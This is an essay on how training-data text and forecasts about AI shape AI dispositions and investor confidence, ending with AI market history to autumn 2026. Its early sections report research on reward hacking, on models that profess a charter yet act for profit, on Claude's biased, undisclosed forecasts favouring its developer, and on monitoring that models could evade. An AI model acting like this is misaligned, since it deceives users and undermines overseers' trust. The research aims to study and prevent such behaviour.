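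Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of good documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by contrast, the effects tended to disappear when the company trained models to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

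Baines and colleagues ran the harshest test, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents described AI dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who sought profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. But if 164 of the examples showed a dispatcher preferring profit, this fell to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter.

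The altered model retained its knowledge of the charter and still stated a preference for rules over profit. After reinforcement learning, some models quoted phrases from the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks sometimes start misbehaving elsewhere, perhaps because the text they were trained on associates cheating with bad AI. The researchers used synthetic documents to convince a model that such cheating was compatible with being a good AI. The belief held up in debate but did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. By contrast, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that using similar documents to break the association eliminated the problem.

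Text about AI in a model's training data seems to affect the model most when later training doesn't address the same behavior or pushes it in the same direction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by giving two models identical later training that left their values open. The models developed different values, depending on which description of their intended character was in their midtraining data.

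It is less clear when in training this data needs to appear. In Tice's study, adding examples of good AI behavior only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout (15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%). Minder and colleagues inserted short moral reflections into about a tenth of the training documents and found that starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better than waiting until the end. On moral dilemmas involving AI, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. Both results may be right, since the reflections stated values and Tice's documents described AI systems' actions.

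### Dispositions and capabilities

All of this evidence concerns dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. It doesn't show that predicting a capability creates it. A model could be trained on the sentence "AI will write software better than any human by 2027" many times without learning to program, because the sentence contains no code.

Tice and colleagues measured capabilities to check for side effects. Adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered their models' average score on seven standard tests by two to four points, and removing text about AI lowered it by one. But they weren't testing forecasts of ability, so the idea remains untested. Baines and colleagues came a little closer. They wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, "Python 4", and then trained models on examples that used only four of its eight special rules. The models used those four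 more often and the other four less often. If documents that explain a rule are such a poor substitute for practice, a prediction alone should have even less effect.

A forecast could still change how much of its ability a model displays. For example, a model that has often read that AI can't do long projects might give up on one early. Correcting that would reveal an ability the model already had, but these studies did not test for this effect. Forecasts of what AI will be *able* to do therefore still depend on money, chips and people to come true, while forecasts of how it will *behave* can also come true more directly, through training data.

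### The case against removing pessimistic forecasts

Developers could respond by deleting gloomy predictions from their training data. The main objection is that the model would then lack the knowledge it needs to help researchers look for deception in other models or to give an informed answer about the risks of AI. It might also fail to recognise the first real temptation it encounters.

Tice's results support the objection. Adding good examples worked far better than deletion (9% against 31%), and combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, so the model learned about the danger and the right response together. This suggests that developers can leave the warnings in and add good examples.

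Defenders of filtering can argue that it did help and lowered scores on the standard tests by only one point, but those tests include hardly any questions about AI, so they would not detect the loss. Narrow filtering is easier to defend. Tice and colleagues accept that developers may want to remove detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model evade the monitoring.

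*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a more precise method, in which researchers predict how much misalignment a set of training data will cause, then use that prediction to filter the data so that less misalignment occurs than they forecast. When they trained GPT-4.1 on data filtered this way, its misalignment score in an automated audit rose by 0.09, compared with 0.13 on the unfiltered data and 0.21 on a random half of the data. The gain from filtering is modest, and the data were ordinary conversations, so the method still needs to be tested on text about AI.

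### AI systems as forecasters

Language models also make forecasts about AI. Each answer usually reaches one user, but when millions of people ask a few models similar questions, the answers together act much like a published forecast.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts depend on who would benefit. In each prompt, a user says he is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The prompts differed only in which of six companies the user named. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

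Some of the shift might be legitimate if a model took the question to be about that company's prospects. A second test largely ruled this out by asking for the chance that *any* company would reach AGI with language models. The user quoted a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, with one AI company tagged at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 again favoured Anthropic, and Gemini again leaned against Google.

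On the bubble question, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely its effect on the estimate. On the AGI question, it usually mentioned neither. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small, and that they developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make it look worse than other models.

Small biases can grow if models learn from one another's forecasts. As an invented example, suppose people put the chance of a crash at 30% on average, and each new model's estimate is the average of the forecasts in its training data, minus two points. If half of those forecasts come from earlier models, successive estimates are 28%, 27% and 26.5%, eventually settling at 26%. If nine tenths come from earlier models, the estimates settle at 10%. Under these assumptions, the total bias settles at b/(1 − w), where b is the bias each model adds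 and w is the share of forecasts that models wrote. Real models don't simply average their training data.

### Records shaped by earlier predictions

To break this loop, a developer would need to know which records earlier predictions had influenced. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026), a research agenda, addresses this problem for data collected over time, such as sales figures. For example, a shop's software predicts that a product will run out, so the shop orders more and sales stay level. A model later trained on those figures may learn that demand was always steady. Similarly, a correct hospital alarm that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm.

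Work on performative prediction already studies how predictions change data, but Xie and colleagues propose three stages for making that influence visible in the records themselves. The first is to store each outcome with the model version, its forecast, the rule for acting on it, the action taken and any human override. The second is to estimate what would have happened under a different action. A log alone isn't enough for this, so it requires explicit assumptions, a simulator or deliberate variation, such as ignoring the forecast in some randomly chosen cases. The third is to score a forecaster's skill separately from the effect of acting on its forecasts. An AI agent that learns from its own history would then mark each observation as unaffected, as a response to an action, or as an unresolved mixture.

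Xie and colleagues tested none of this, and they don't discuss forecasts of AI. Their first stage would be easiest to apply to text, since a developer could label forecasts that a model wrote and give them less weight in the next model's training, which would lower w. It would be much harder to apply to the industry's own figures. Chip orders since 2023 are an unresolved mixture, because buyers don't record which forecasts persuaded them, and no company is likely to ignore its forecasts at random when it decides whether to build a data centre.

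## Why confidence can collapse or surge suddenly

Confidence can change far more than the evidence does, so a sudden loss of confidence, such as the heavy selling of AI shares in autumn 2026, may not be due to a piece of bad news. People may copy one another's choices, or believe in AI mainly because others do. They may discover late that old promises have failed. Those who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell even if they are as confident as ever.

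### Copying other people's choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and independent work by the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how sensible people can all make the same mistake by learning from one another. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back an AI company, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each investor privately tests the company's product, and the test is right two times in three. Everyone sees what earlier investors decided, but not their test results.

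The first investor follows her test result. If she invests, everybody knows that her result was good. If the second investor also gets a good result, he invests too. If his result is bad, the two results cancel out, and we assume for now that he follows his own result.

If both invest, the third investor knows that both had good results. Even if her own result is bad, the evidence is two to one in the company's favour, so she invests. Later investors therefore can't tell her result from her decision, and the fourth faces the same choice she did. From then on everyone invests, whatever their tests show. If the company is bad, the first two results will both be wrong one time in nine (⅓ × ⅓), and everyone will then invest in it.

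If the first two investors disagree, the process starts over with the third, and the crowd can again go wrong. It eventually settles on the wrong choice one time in five. Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that an undecided investor tosses a coin, which makes each decision less informative. The crowd is then wrong 2/9 of the time after two decisions and 2/7 of the time in the end. It is right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% each investor would achieve alone. If 25 investors had shared their test results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 96% of the time.

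A cascade is also easy to break, because the crowd's agreement rests on very little evidence. Suppose a thousand investors have backed the company under the coin-toss rule. Their decisions contain only as much evidence as the first two, which puts the chance that the company is good at 71%. Then a journalist publishes one bad test, no more reliable than any investor's, and the chance falls to 56%. If the next investor's own test is also bad, the chance falls to 38% and she stays out. If the investor after her also stays out, everyone who follows will stay out too, whatever their tests show. The published test eventually turns the crowd against the company four times in seven if the company is bad, and one time in seven if it is good. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private information can break a long cascade.

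One possible real example of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers were offered hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This is weak evidence for a cascade, because the growers had eaten the corn by then and may have been acting on their own experience instead of copying each other.

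Experiments provide better evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research, including a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. In another experiment, people in several separate music markets could see which songs others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market had little connection with its popularity in another.

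Cascades should therefore leave signs in data. Early choices should matter far more than later ones, and similar groups that start separately should reach different outcomes. Private opinion should also differ from public behaviour. In the example, if the company is bad, about two thirds of the investors in the cascade have seen bad results and invested anyway. A survey could detect this by asking investors what their own tests found, separately from what they bought.

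Behaviour should also reverse more often than the facts change. In an example from the 2021 survey, there is a 10% chance that someone redraws the right answer at random just before the 101st person decides, so a 5% chance that it changes. That possibility is enough to make the 101st person follow her own information again. The crowd reverses its behaviour a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

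Cascades are unlikely when people's choices reveal the reasons behind them. If everyone could see exactly how much each investor put in, a slightly smaller investment would reveal a slightly worse test. But seeing exact choices doesn't always prevent a cascade. In Banerjee's model, people choose any number between 0 and 1 and earn money only if they match a hidden number exactly. Copying someone who might be exactly right is better than adjusting her number slightly, so people can still settle on a wrong one.

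Market prices are a stronger obstacle to cascades. If two investors buy shares and the price rises to reflect what they probably knew, someone with a bad test result will find the shares too expensive and may sell, which reveals her information. For this reason, the economists Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky ruled out cascades among informed traders in their model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes exceptions, including privately held companies that are hard to resell and that investors value very differently. Regardless of their information, investors with high private valuations may then buy and those with low ones may sell. Cascades are therefore more plausible in funding rounds for private AI developers than in the continuously traded shares of a large chipmaker.

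An investor whom others believe to be better informed can start a cascade alone. If her tests are right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second investor does best to copy her even if his own test disagrees. So do all the later investors, which means the whole crowd relies on a single test. When many investors follow a famous fund into an AI company, their number may therefore be much weaker evidence of the company's prospects than it seems.

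### When belief depends on other people's belief

In a cascade, people copy others who may know something they don't. Investors may also care what others believe because their own returns depend on it. For example, if an AI developer needs $50 billion and can raise it only from many investors, each investor's prospects depend on how many others are confident enough to invest.

Suppose that x is the share of investors who are confident this year, and that next year's share is

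a + 0.8x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

Here a is the share of investors whom the technology itself convinces, regardless of what others think. Another 80% follow other investors. Each follower asks two investors at random and adopts their opinion if they agree. If they disagree, the follower asks two more, and so on until a pair agrees. If 75% of investors are confident this year, 90% of the followers will be confident next year. The remaining investors, who are neither convinced by the technology nor followers, stay unconvinced. This is the earlier example of investors who copy one another, with a in place of 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

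When a = 0.03, confidence can stay at 75%, because 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.75, or at about 3%. The tipping point between these two levels is about 65%. If a scare briefly reduces confidence from 75% to 70%, confidence recovers, but if the scare reduces it to 60%, confidence keeps falling to about 3%, even though the technology is as convincing as before.

Now suppose that a falls to 0.02, because one investor in a hundred has stopped finding the technology convincing in itself. The upper resting point no longer exists. It disappears when a drops below about 0.024, and the only place left for confidence to settle is about 2%. The fall does not look dramatic at first:

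| Years after a falls to 0.02 | Share of investors who are confident |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 22 | 58% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 26 | 29% |
| 28 | 4% |

For fifteen years confidence declines by about half a percentage point a year. Then most of it disappears within six. Somebody looking for the cause in year 26 would find no news, because the change that mattered happened 26 years earlier. (If investors consulted one another every week, the same path would take about six months.)

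Restoring a to 0.03 would not bring confidence back, because the low resting point still exists at that value. As the technology improves and a rises, confidence climbs slowly to about 30%. The low resting point vanishes only when a exceeds about 0.18, and confidence then surges to about 98%. Modest improvements in AI products could therefore have almost no visible effect for years and then appear to convince everybody at once.

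If belief depends on belief, data on confidence should show this gap between the two thresholds, and lost confidence should not return when the evidence returns to its old level. Confidence should also recover more slowly from small scares as a collapse approaches. When a is 0.10, confidence settles at about 89%, and a small disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size each year. When a is 0.03, about three quarters of it remains after a year.

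The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin challenged the idea that shared belief can settle at several levels. They studied cases in which an action becomes more rewarding as more people take it, such as selling a currency that the government can defend only against a limited attack. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* and *Global Games* (2000), they found that several outcomes may be possible only because everyone is assumed to know the underlying situation exactly. If each person instead has a slightly noisy private estimate, there is often only one equilibrium.

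A simple investment game shows why. Investing pays v + s − 1, where v is the quality of a project and s is the share of other people who invest, and staying out pays nothing. Suppose everyone knows that v is 0.6. Each person gains 0.6 by investing if everyone else invests, but loses 0.4 by investing alone, so it can make sense either for everyone to invest or for nobody to.

Now suppose that people have only private estimates of v, which differ slightly, and that they invest when their estimate is above some cutoff. An investor whose estimate is at the cutoff can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than hers, so she expects half of them to invest. She is indifferent when v + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the cutoff must be 0.5. Almost everyone invests if the project's quality is 0.51, but almost nobody does if it is 0.49.

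Confidence can still collapse suddenly in this game, but it does so because v changes, not because the mood does. It returns as soon as v goes back above 0.5. The two accounts therefore predict different things after a crash, and a researcher could tell them apart by checking whether investors come back at the same level of revenue or model performance at which they left.

Morris and Shin's answer, a single cutoff, depends on people being unsure what others think. A published forecast that everybody reads, and that everybody knows the others have read, gives them a common number to act on. If the forecast is precise enough compared with their private estimates, several outcomes become possible again. A famous forecast of AGI could therefore make investment depend more on what investors expect of one another, even if the forecast is well founded.

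### Markets made of forecasts

Economists can observe how beliefs depend on other beliefs by paying people in a laboratory to forecast a price that their own forecasts determine. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares two such markets. The first write-up of the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), reports that 78 people took part in Amsterdam in 2003, in 13 groups of six.

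The rules appear in del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, which repeated the experiment with language models. In each of 50 rounds, the six members of a group forecast the next price without talking to one another. If m is their average forecast, the price in the two kinds of market is, apart from a little random noise:

- positive feedback: 20/21 × (m + 3)
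- negative feedback: 20/21 × (123 − m)

The first resembles a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy and so push the price up. The second resembles a market for a crop, as in Buck's wheat example, where growers' reactions to a high forecast push the price down. In both, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60, and raising the average forecast by one point moves the price by 20/21 of a point, up in the first and down in the second.

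The prices nevertheless behaved very differently. Under negative feedback, they usually reached 60 within ten rounds. Under positive feedback, they swung widely and often stayed away from 60. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), which uses data from 12 experiments with positive feedback and six with negative, reports this as the typical result.

The two markets behave differently because different mistakes reduce the forecasters' earnings. The formulas alone do not explain the difference, since if everybody always forecast that the last price would continue, the gap from 60 would shrink by one twenty-first per round in both markets and take about 14 rounds to halve. Forecasters earned up to 1,300 points a round, and nothing if they were wrong by more than seven. If all six forecast 70 under negative feedback, the price is about 50.5, so they earn nothing and quickly learn to forecast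 something else. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, so they earn almost the full amount even though the price is far above 60. Almost any shared forecast in this market produces a price close to the forecast, so an accurate record gives the forecasters no sign that the price is too high.

Positive feedback rewarded people who followed the trend. On average, participants in those markets added about 0.67 of the last price change to their forecasts, so after a rise of 10 points they expected nearly seven more. Participants in the negative feedback markets added nothing.

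An earlier experiment by Hommes and colleagues in 2008 produced larger swings. Participants had to forecast an asset's price two periods ahead. They knew that the asset paid an average dividend of 3 and that the interest rate was 5%, so they could have worked out that it was worth 3/0.05, or 60. This value never changed and nobody received any news, but five of the six groups produced a bubble. Across all six groups, the price peaked on average at about thirteen times the asset's value. Bubbles took almost 16 rounds to form on average, and the price then halved in about three.

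Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated this experiment with 15 language models, putting six copies of the same model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Five models formed bubbles. Seven didn't, but their forecasts were still biased, and three kept the price at or very near 60. Here are some of the results:

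| Who forecast the price | Markets with a bubble | Rounds to form | Rounds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | – | – |

Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles require models of middling ability, because weak models can't extrapolate a curve and strong ones work out that the asset is worth 60. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, it stopped producing bubbles.

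Strong models did not keep mixed markets calm, however. The researchers put six different models in one market, only two of which had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half of 50 runs produced a bubble, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. In 12% of runs, the market stayed fairly calm for 25 rounds before a bubble began. The price sometimes rose higher than it could have if the two models that identified the value had kept forecasting 60, so those models must have raised their forecasts too.

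The researchers then put one strong model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when this earned them little. Gemini reasoned about what the other forecasters would predict and earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini also made the swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. A participant in a bubble can therefore know what an asset is worth and still do better by predicting what others will forecast, as Keynes thought investors did.

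The replication by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows that a small change in one forecast can end a rise. They used two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the price also settled under negative feedback with both. Under positive feedback, the price soon stopped slightly above 60 with GPT-4 but went through long swings with GPT-3.5. In one of these swings, the price stopped rising when one of the six copies forecast 2.5 points less than it had the round before, even though it still predicted a further rise in its written explanation. The researchers attribute the lower number to the randomness in the model's answers. The other copies responded to the stalled growth, and within a few rounds all six were forecasting a decline.

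AI has markets of both kinds. The market for shares in AI companies resembles the positive kind, because people who expect a higher price buy. The market for renting computing capacity is closer to the negative kind, because people who expect high rents build data centres, which lowers rents. But the crop market settled quickly because its forecasters learned the price after every round. Data centres take years to build, so companies may commit to several rounds of building before they learn the result of the first. The laboratory problem was also easier because participants could calculate the right value, which nobody can do for a company that may or may not build AGI.

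### When disappointment arrives late

The forecasters in these markets learned of their errors immediately, whereas claims about AI may take years to check. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2019) shows how this delay could produce a long rise in confidence and then a sudden fall. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler wanted to explain the "hype cycle", a chart from the consultancy Gartner in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then partly recover. The chart doesn't include a mechanism for this path.

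In their model, enthusiastic claims about a technology enter a public pool at a steady rate λ, and the size of the pool measures how confident people are. Experts examine the claims at a faster rate μ, always taking the one that has waited longest. If a claim has waited less than a time T, nobody has yet found anything wrong with it, so the experts return it to the pool as a new claim. If it has waited longer than T, its flaws have become apparent, so they discard it.

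Suppose, for illustration, that 10 claims arrive each month, the experts examine 50, and flaws become apparent after six months. At first the experts return every claim to the pool, which grows by 10 a month. After 30 months it holds 300 claims, so a new claim waits six months before the experts examine it. From then on, every new claim's flaws will be apparent by the time the experts reach it. They reach the first of these claims in month 36, when the pool holds 360. They then discard all 50 claims they examine each month while only 10 arrive, so the pool falls to 60 in seven and a half months.

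Hashemi and colleagues compare a sudden fall in confidence to a Tantalus cup, which has a hidden siphon. Water rises slowly until it covers the top of the siphon, and then most of it drains away at once. In the model, the fall comes from the backlog of old claims that nobody had looked at again. Neither the arrival rate of new claims nor the experts' speed changes at the peak.

The pool shrinks by μT claims from peak to trough, which is 300 in this example. It takes μT/λ months to grow by that much (30 months here) and μT/(μ − λ) months to shrink again (7.5 months). The published formula for the full cycle gives only about 18 months instead of 37.5, apparently because one of its denominators has μ where λ belongs. Confidence falls faster than it rose only if the experts examine claims more than twice as fast as new ones arrive, so the model does not show that disappointment must be swift.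 If 40 claims arrived each month instead of 10, the rise would take 7.5 months and the fall 30.

The fall is proportional to T, so claims that take twice as long to check produce a fall twice as large. This suggests that a claim like "AGI by 2030" could produce a bigger swing than one about next month's model. A promise with no date would never leave the pool, which is one way to understand Belsunces Gonçalves's argument that vague promises about AGI keep attracting money.

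The model is seriously limited because it assumes that every claim eventually disappoints, though some forecasts of AI progress have come true a little late. It can therefore describe the shape of a disillusionment but can't predict whether one will happen. Hashemi and colleagues also did not fit the model to data. A researcher could test it by collecting dated claims about AI and checking whether confidence fell when many of them came due, and whether people abandoned the oldest claims first while new ones kept appearing at the usual rate.

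### Borrowing and forced sales

Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money may have to sell them even if they haven't changed their minds about AI. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares and borrowed $60 million to buy them. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 40% of the shares' value. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $90 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $30 million, a third of their value. To get back to 40%, the fund must sell $15 million of shares, a sixth of its holding, and use the money to repay part of the loan, even if its managers still expect AGI by 2030.

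Those sales push the price down further and force more sales. Let L be the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, which is 2.5 at the start of this example. A small price fall of r forces indebted investors to sell about (L − 1)r of their shares. If selling 1% of their shares lowers the price by k%, each fall causes another that is k(L − 1) times as large. The total fall is the first one multiplied by

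1/(1 − k(L − 1))

If L is 2.5 and k is 0.4 (an invented figure), an initial fall of 2% forces sales that lower the price by another 1.2%, then 0.72%, and so on, adding up to 5%. If investors' own money covers only a quarter of the shares, L is 4 and each fall is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the selling continues until lenders relax their terms or somebody without debts decides to buy. Successive falls grow instead of shrinking once L passes 3.5, so a modest increase in borrowing can turn a market that absorbs bad news into one that collapses after it.

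Borrowing also magnifies surges. If the price rises by 10%, the fund's shares are worth $110 million and its own money grows to $50 million. It can now hold $125 million of shares, so it can borrow another $15 million to buy more, which raises the price again.

Forced sales should look different from a loss of belief in the data. If sales are forced, the investors with the most debt should sell the most, whatever they think of AI, and they should also sell assets unrelated to AI to raise cash. Prices should partly recover once they have finished, and surveys of what people expect from AI might hardly change. The AI companies' own bonds and leases usually add financial pressure more slowly, because a lender can't normally demand its money back just because a share price has fallen.

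Forced sales can still set off the other mechanisms. Other investors often can't tell whether the seller needed cash or had learned something bad about AI. If they assume bad news, they may sell too, starting a cascade even though the original sales contained no information about AI. In the example of shared belief, with a at 0.03, a fall in prices that reduced confidence from 75% to 60% would push it past the tipping point. Confidence would then keep falling to about 3%, even if the indebted investors had finished selling and the technology convinced as many people as before.

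## Collapses and surges of confidence in AI, 1973 to 2026

People have lost confidence in AI several times since the 1970s, usually after ordinary news such as a critical report, a cheaper rival product or a missed sales target. The news explains part of each loss of confidence. The rest may come from people copying one another, selling assets to repay debts, or giving up because they expect others to.

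### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had earlier studied election forecasts, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would mostly solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Governments funded much of the research, so these forecasts helped raise money and gave officials claims they could check.

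Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots and programs, whose builders hoped they would connect those two areas. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that weighs ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to consider, and at twenty steps it has a hundred billion billion. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones.

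Leading AI researchers argued with Lighthill in a televised debate, but the Council limited its support to a few universities. In the United States, Congress had pressed the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a clear military use. The department's research agency, DARPA, ended a five-year speech recognition programme in 1976 without the follow-up researchers had expected, although the best system could handle about a thousand words.

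Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his time, and American budgets were tightening for reasons unrelated to AI, so the disappointment can be explained without reflexive effects. But each round of promises had led to larger ones, which made the eventual disappointment greater. Daniel Crevier's history of the field, *AI* (1993), quotes the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers fell short of their first promises to DARPA, felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more.

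Lighthill's verdict also became harder to refute, because the British researchers who lost funding as a result could not show that he had been too gloomy. Large-scale British support returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million. By then, expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, had given some grounds for optimism. But Japan had announced an ambitious plan for "fifth-generation" computers. The British government restored funding more because it feared being left behind if that forecast came true than because anyone had answered Lighthill's objection.

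### The "AI winter" warning and the Lisp machines

By 1984 companies were buying expert systems and the special computers that ran them, called Lisp machines after the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Each machine cost tens of thousands of dollars.

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. In *The Dark Ages of AI*, the transcript that AI Magazine published in 1985, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case five years ahead in which the military's AI programme collapses, the start-ups fail, large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought even a mild version unlikely, and wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. Crevier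 instead credits the warning to Minsky and Roger Schank, and describes it as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp programs about as well for much less money. Crevier estimates that an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. DARPA's new head of computing research, who regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming, also cut spending on AI. Many customers had found expert systems expensive to maintain and prone to absurd errors outside their narrow subjects.

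The warning probably did little to cause this. Companies kept buying for about three years after it was given, which is a long delay for a panic. Price was also sufficient reason for a buyer in 1987 to choose a workstation, whatever she had read about AI. If anything, the warning failed, because the field did not adopt the discipline McDermott asked for in time to protect itself.

The chain reaction explains how the collapse spread better than how it started. Cheap workstations hurt the makers of Lisp machines but helped AI research by making its tools cheaper. Yet researchers in unrelated parts of the field spent years avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" in grant proposals, as McDermott had imagined, because they expected funders to react badly to it. The phrase "AI winter" may have contributed by giving funders a name for the pattern and researchers a reason to expect it.

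### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3%. Investors had believed that leading AI models would need ever more of Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests, and had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million.

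That figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had stated. DeepSeek had published it in December, a month before the fall, and had released R1 a week before the fall. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the story reached people who didn't follow AI research. An investor who already knew the figure learned almost nothing new about chips that weekend, but learned that other investors would now have heard about it.

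This fits the earlier account of public signals, which let people act on what they expect others to do. Another possible explanation is that most fund managers don't read technical reports from Chinese laboratories, so many may have first heard the news on Sunday. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% on the Tuesday and set a new record by the end of June.

The market's fall implied a forecast that demand for chips would weaken, which proved wrong. Within a fortnight Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending plans for 2025 of about $75 billion and $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. The swing in confidence did not affect the companies' budgets, partly because they were still paying for data centres mostly from their own profits, which left them less exposed to the market than companies that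 have to borrow.

### Timelines in 2025 and 2026

AGI forecasters also revised their dates over these two years, though not all in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 in early 2024 and around 2030 by early 2026. In between, his team had rebuilt its model with a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. Kokotajlo and his colleagues then moved their dates earlier in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). They now thought that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, compared with the seven months METR had calculated a year earlier.

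The move from 2027 to 2030 makes the loss of confidence look larger than it was. The date was about three years away in early 2024 and about four years away in early 2026. A forecaster who always thinks AGI is three years away must move her date one year later every year, even though her confidence never changes. About two years passed between the forecasts, which accounts for most of the three-year shift.

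On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later over the same period, and in late July 2026 it was August 2028. This may be partly because the question requires a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school mathematics from images of the exam paper, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. Companies have little reason to build one system with that combination of abilities and prove that it qualifies, so the date can move later even as models improve.

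These movements show little sign of a cascade. The two groups could read the same charts and each other's forecasts, but their dates did not move together, as they should have if the groups had mostly been copying. AI Futures also published its reasons for each change, so readers can check that the move to later dates followed a change in the model and the move to earlier dates followed a change in the data. Copying within each group is harder to rule out, since Metaculus forecasters can see the current median before they enter their own forecasts.

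### The fall of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79. Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, and Lisa Su, who runs the rival chipmaker AMD, said demand for computing still exceeded supply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). That week, The Korea Times' *Nasdaq hits record high as investors focus on earnings* (2026) reported that analysts expected profits at S&P 500 companies to be over 30% higher than a year before, mostly because of AI. A UBS strategist remained confident about AI but noted that fewer and fewer companies were responsible for the gains.

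Shares began to fall well before the most dramatic news. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost more than 4% in November and ended the month about 13% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Those figures imply that it had already fallen roughly 9 or 10% by the end of October.

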